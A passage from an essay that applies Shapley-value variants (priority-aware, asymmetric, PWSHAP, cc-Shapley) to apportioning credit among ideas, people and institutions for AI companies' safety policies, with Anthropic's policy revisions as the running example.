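For AI companies, the second assumption is almost certainly false. A company whose founders worry about catastrophes is more likely to employ people who champion safety policies, and more likely to adopt such policies even without those people. We could try to measure and control for the founders' views, but there are few companies to compare.

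The fourth assumption is doubtful too. If the idea also influenced the British government, which then urged companies to adopt policies, that urging could have encouraged champions to speak up and managers to agree with them. The assumption also involves a company that knows the idea but has only the champions it would have had without the idea, a combination no experiment could produce.

### Shapley values that follow a causal order

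The ordinary Shapley value avoids counting the same effect twice, but it averages over every order of arrival, including those in which an idea arrives after the people it inspired. In 1992 the mathematicians Ulrich Faigle and Walter Kern proposed averaging only over orders that respect known precedence, a method explained in *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The table applies their method to the safety-test example, where the three channels together produce an outcome of 100.

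| What we know about the order | Ideas | People | Institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25 | 40 | 35 |
| Ideas come before people | 3.3 | 63.3 | 33.3 |
| Ideas come before people and institutions | 0 | 55 | 45 |
| Ideas come first, then people, then institutions | 0 | 30 | 70 |

Ideas lose almost all their credit when they come first, because in this example an idea achieves nothing until somebody acts on it. If we know only that ideas come before the other two channels, the ordinary Shapley value divides the remaining credit between people and institutions. *Beyond Shapley* (2026) uses a similar shortcut to speed up these calculations when a single cause precedes all the others.

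Lee and colleagues also give each cause a weight. A cause with a larger weight tends to arrive later, as far as the known order allows. If we know only that ideas come before people, and we give institutions three times the weight of the other two channels, the credit becomes 1 for ideas, 50 for people and 49 for institutions.

Lee and colleagues recommend varying one weight at a time to see how much the credit changes, which they call "priority sweeping". Here, the credit for institutions can range from 10 to 70. The weights were designed for problems such as valuing training data, where a buyer may trust some sources more than others. It is hard to think of a similar reason for giving institutions a particular weight in the history of AI safety, so the range is more informative than any single figure in it.

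It seems wrong for an idea to get no credit just because it came first. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) avoids this with a value function in which later causes respond to earlier ones. Frye and colleagues trained a model on census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value. But when the researchers placed sex, age, race and native country before features such as marital status and education, sex received the most credit of any feature, because it helped predict many of the later ones.

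We can do the same with the idea and the champion. In the middle column below, there is no champion until we add one. In the last column, a champion may appear in response to the idea, with the probabilities given earlier. Adding the champion makes their presence certain.

| Order | Idea / champion, if the champion does not respond | Idea / champion, if the champion responds |
|---|---|---|
| Idea first | 0.10 / 0.60 | 0.45 / 0.24 |
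| Champion first | 0.60 / 0.10 | 0.60 / 0.09 |
| Average of both orders | 0.35 / 0.35 | 0.525 / 0.165 |

When the idea is credited first, its share is 14 per cent if the champion does not respond and 65 per cent if the champion does. In the second case, the idea gets 0.45, which is its total effect from the mediation analysis, and the champion gets only the 0.24 gained by making sure that a champion appears. These two numbers add up to the total only because the idea has received all the credit for the champions it recruited.

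Frye and colleagues describe one version that puts root causes first and another that puts immediate causes first, and they do not claim that causal knowledge settles which order to use. *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (2023) likewise presents the choice as a preference about which causes should receive the credit for interactions. Two historians could therefore agree about who influenced whom and still choose different versions.

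Another approach, *PWSHAP* (Ter-Minassian, Clivio and colleagues, 2023), keeps the routes separate. In one example, a model predicts college admissions. An applicant's sex may affect the result through their choice of department, and also directly through prejudice. Reporting the two effects separately is more useful than giving one score for sex, because only the direct effect is clearly unfair. We could similarly report what an idea achieved through its champions separately from what it achieved when managers just read about it.

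Statistics about which companies have champions could still mislead us. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood-sugar test. Breakfast and diabetes both raise the reading, so if the reading is high and the patient ate a lot, diabetes is a less likely explanation. Ordinary Shapley values therefore make it look as though a large breakfast protects against diabetes. Martin and Haufe avoid this error by calculating what would happen if we set the blood sugar ourselves instead of observing it.

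A historian who studied only companies with safety frameworks could make the same mistake. If either a champion or government pressure can lead to a framework, companies in this group that faced no pressure will usually have had a champion, so government pressure could seem to drive champions away.

### When institutions produce people and ideas

The influence described so far ran from ideas to people to institutions, but institutions also influenced people and ideas. Anthropic hired Karnofsky in January 2025 to work on its policy, and he helped develop new ideas that changed the company, leading the rewrite that produced version 3.0. The new risk reports grew out of a report on safeguards that Anthropic had written under the old policy.

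The policy also affected research. Karnofsky says researchers prioritized Constitutional Classifiers, which block dangerous requests and answers, largely because the policy required Anthropic to make its safeguards hard to evade. He believes Anthropic would not have achieved the same protection without something like the policy. He has an interest in thinking so, but his account is more credible because he also argues that the policy may have led the company to neglect more ordinary security work.

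This feedback is a problem for any method that needs a one-way order, because no order can put ideas before people, people before institutions and institutions before ideas. Lee and colleagues' method does not allow such loops, and Martin and Haufe assume there are none. The software package described in *shapr* (2025) lets users group causes that affect one another and treat them as equals. But all three channels would belong to the same group, so there would be no order among them.

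We can remove the loop by dating the causes, since no later event affects an earlier one. The 2023 proposal influenced Anthropic's 2023 policy, which gave the company a reason to hire Karnofsky in 2025. His work then influenced its decision to adopt a new policy in 2026. In *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) study the training of an AI model, where the stages are already separate. They estimate how the finished model would have behaved if one stage of training had not changed it.

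Historians have to choose the stages, and their choice affects how much credit each channel gets. Suppose that version 3.0 needed all four of the dated causes. The ordinary Shapley value gives each cause a quarter of the credit, so institutions, which account for two of them, get half. They would get a third if we counted each channel once. Anthropic's list of versions shows that it published eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026, and counting each one separately would raise the institutions' share of the latest version further.

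Assigning credit in date order makes the result more extreme. If each cause stays absent until its turn, nothing happens until Anthropic's decision in 2026, so that decision gets all the credit. If each cause automatically leads to the next, the 2023 proposal gets all the credit.

We can't restore a single share for institutions by grouping Anthropic's 2023 and 2026 decisions under the Owen value while also keeping events in date order. The Owen value uses only orders in which the members of a group arrive consecutively, and Karnofsky's work came between the two decisions.
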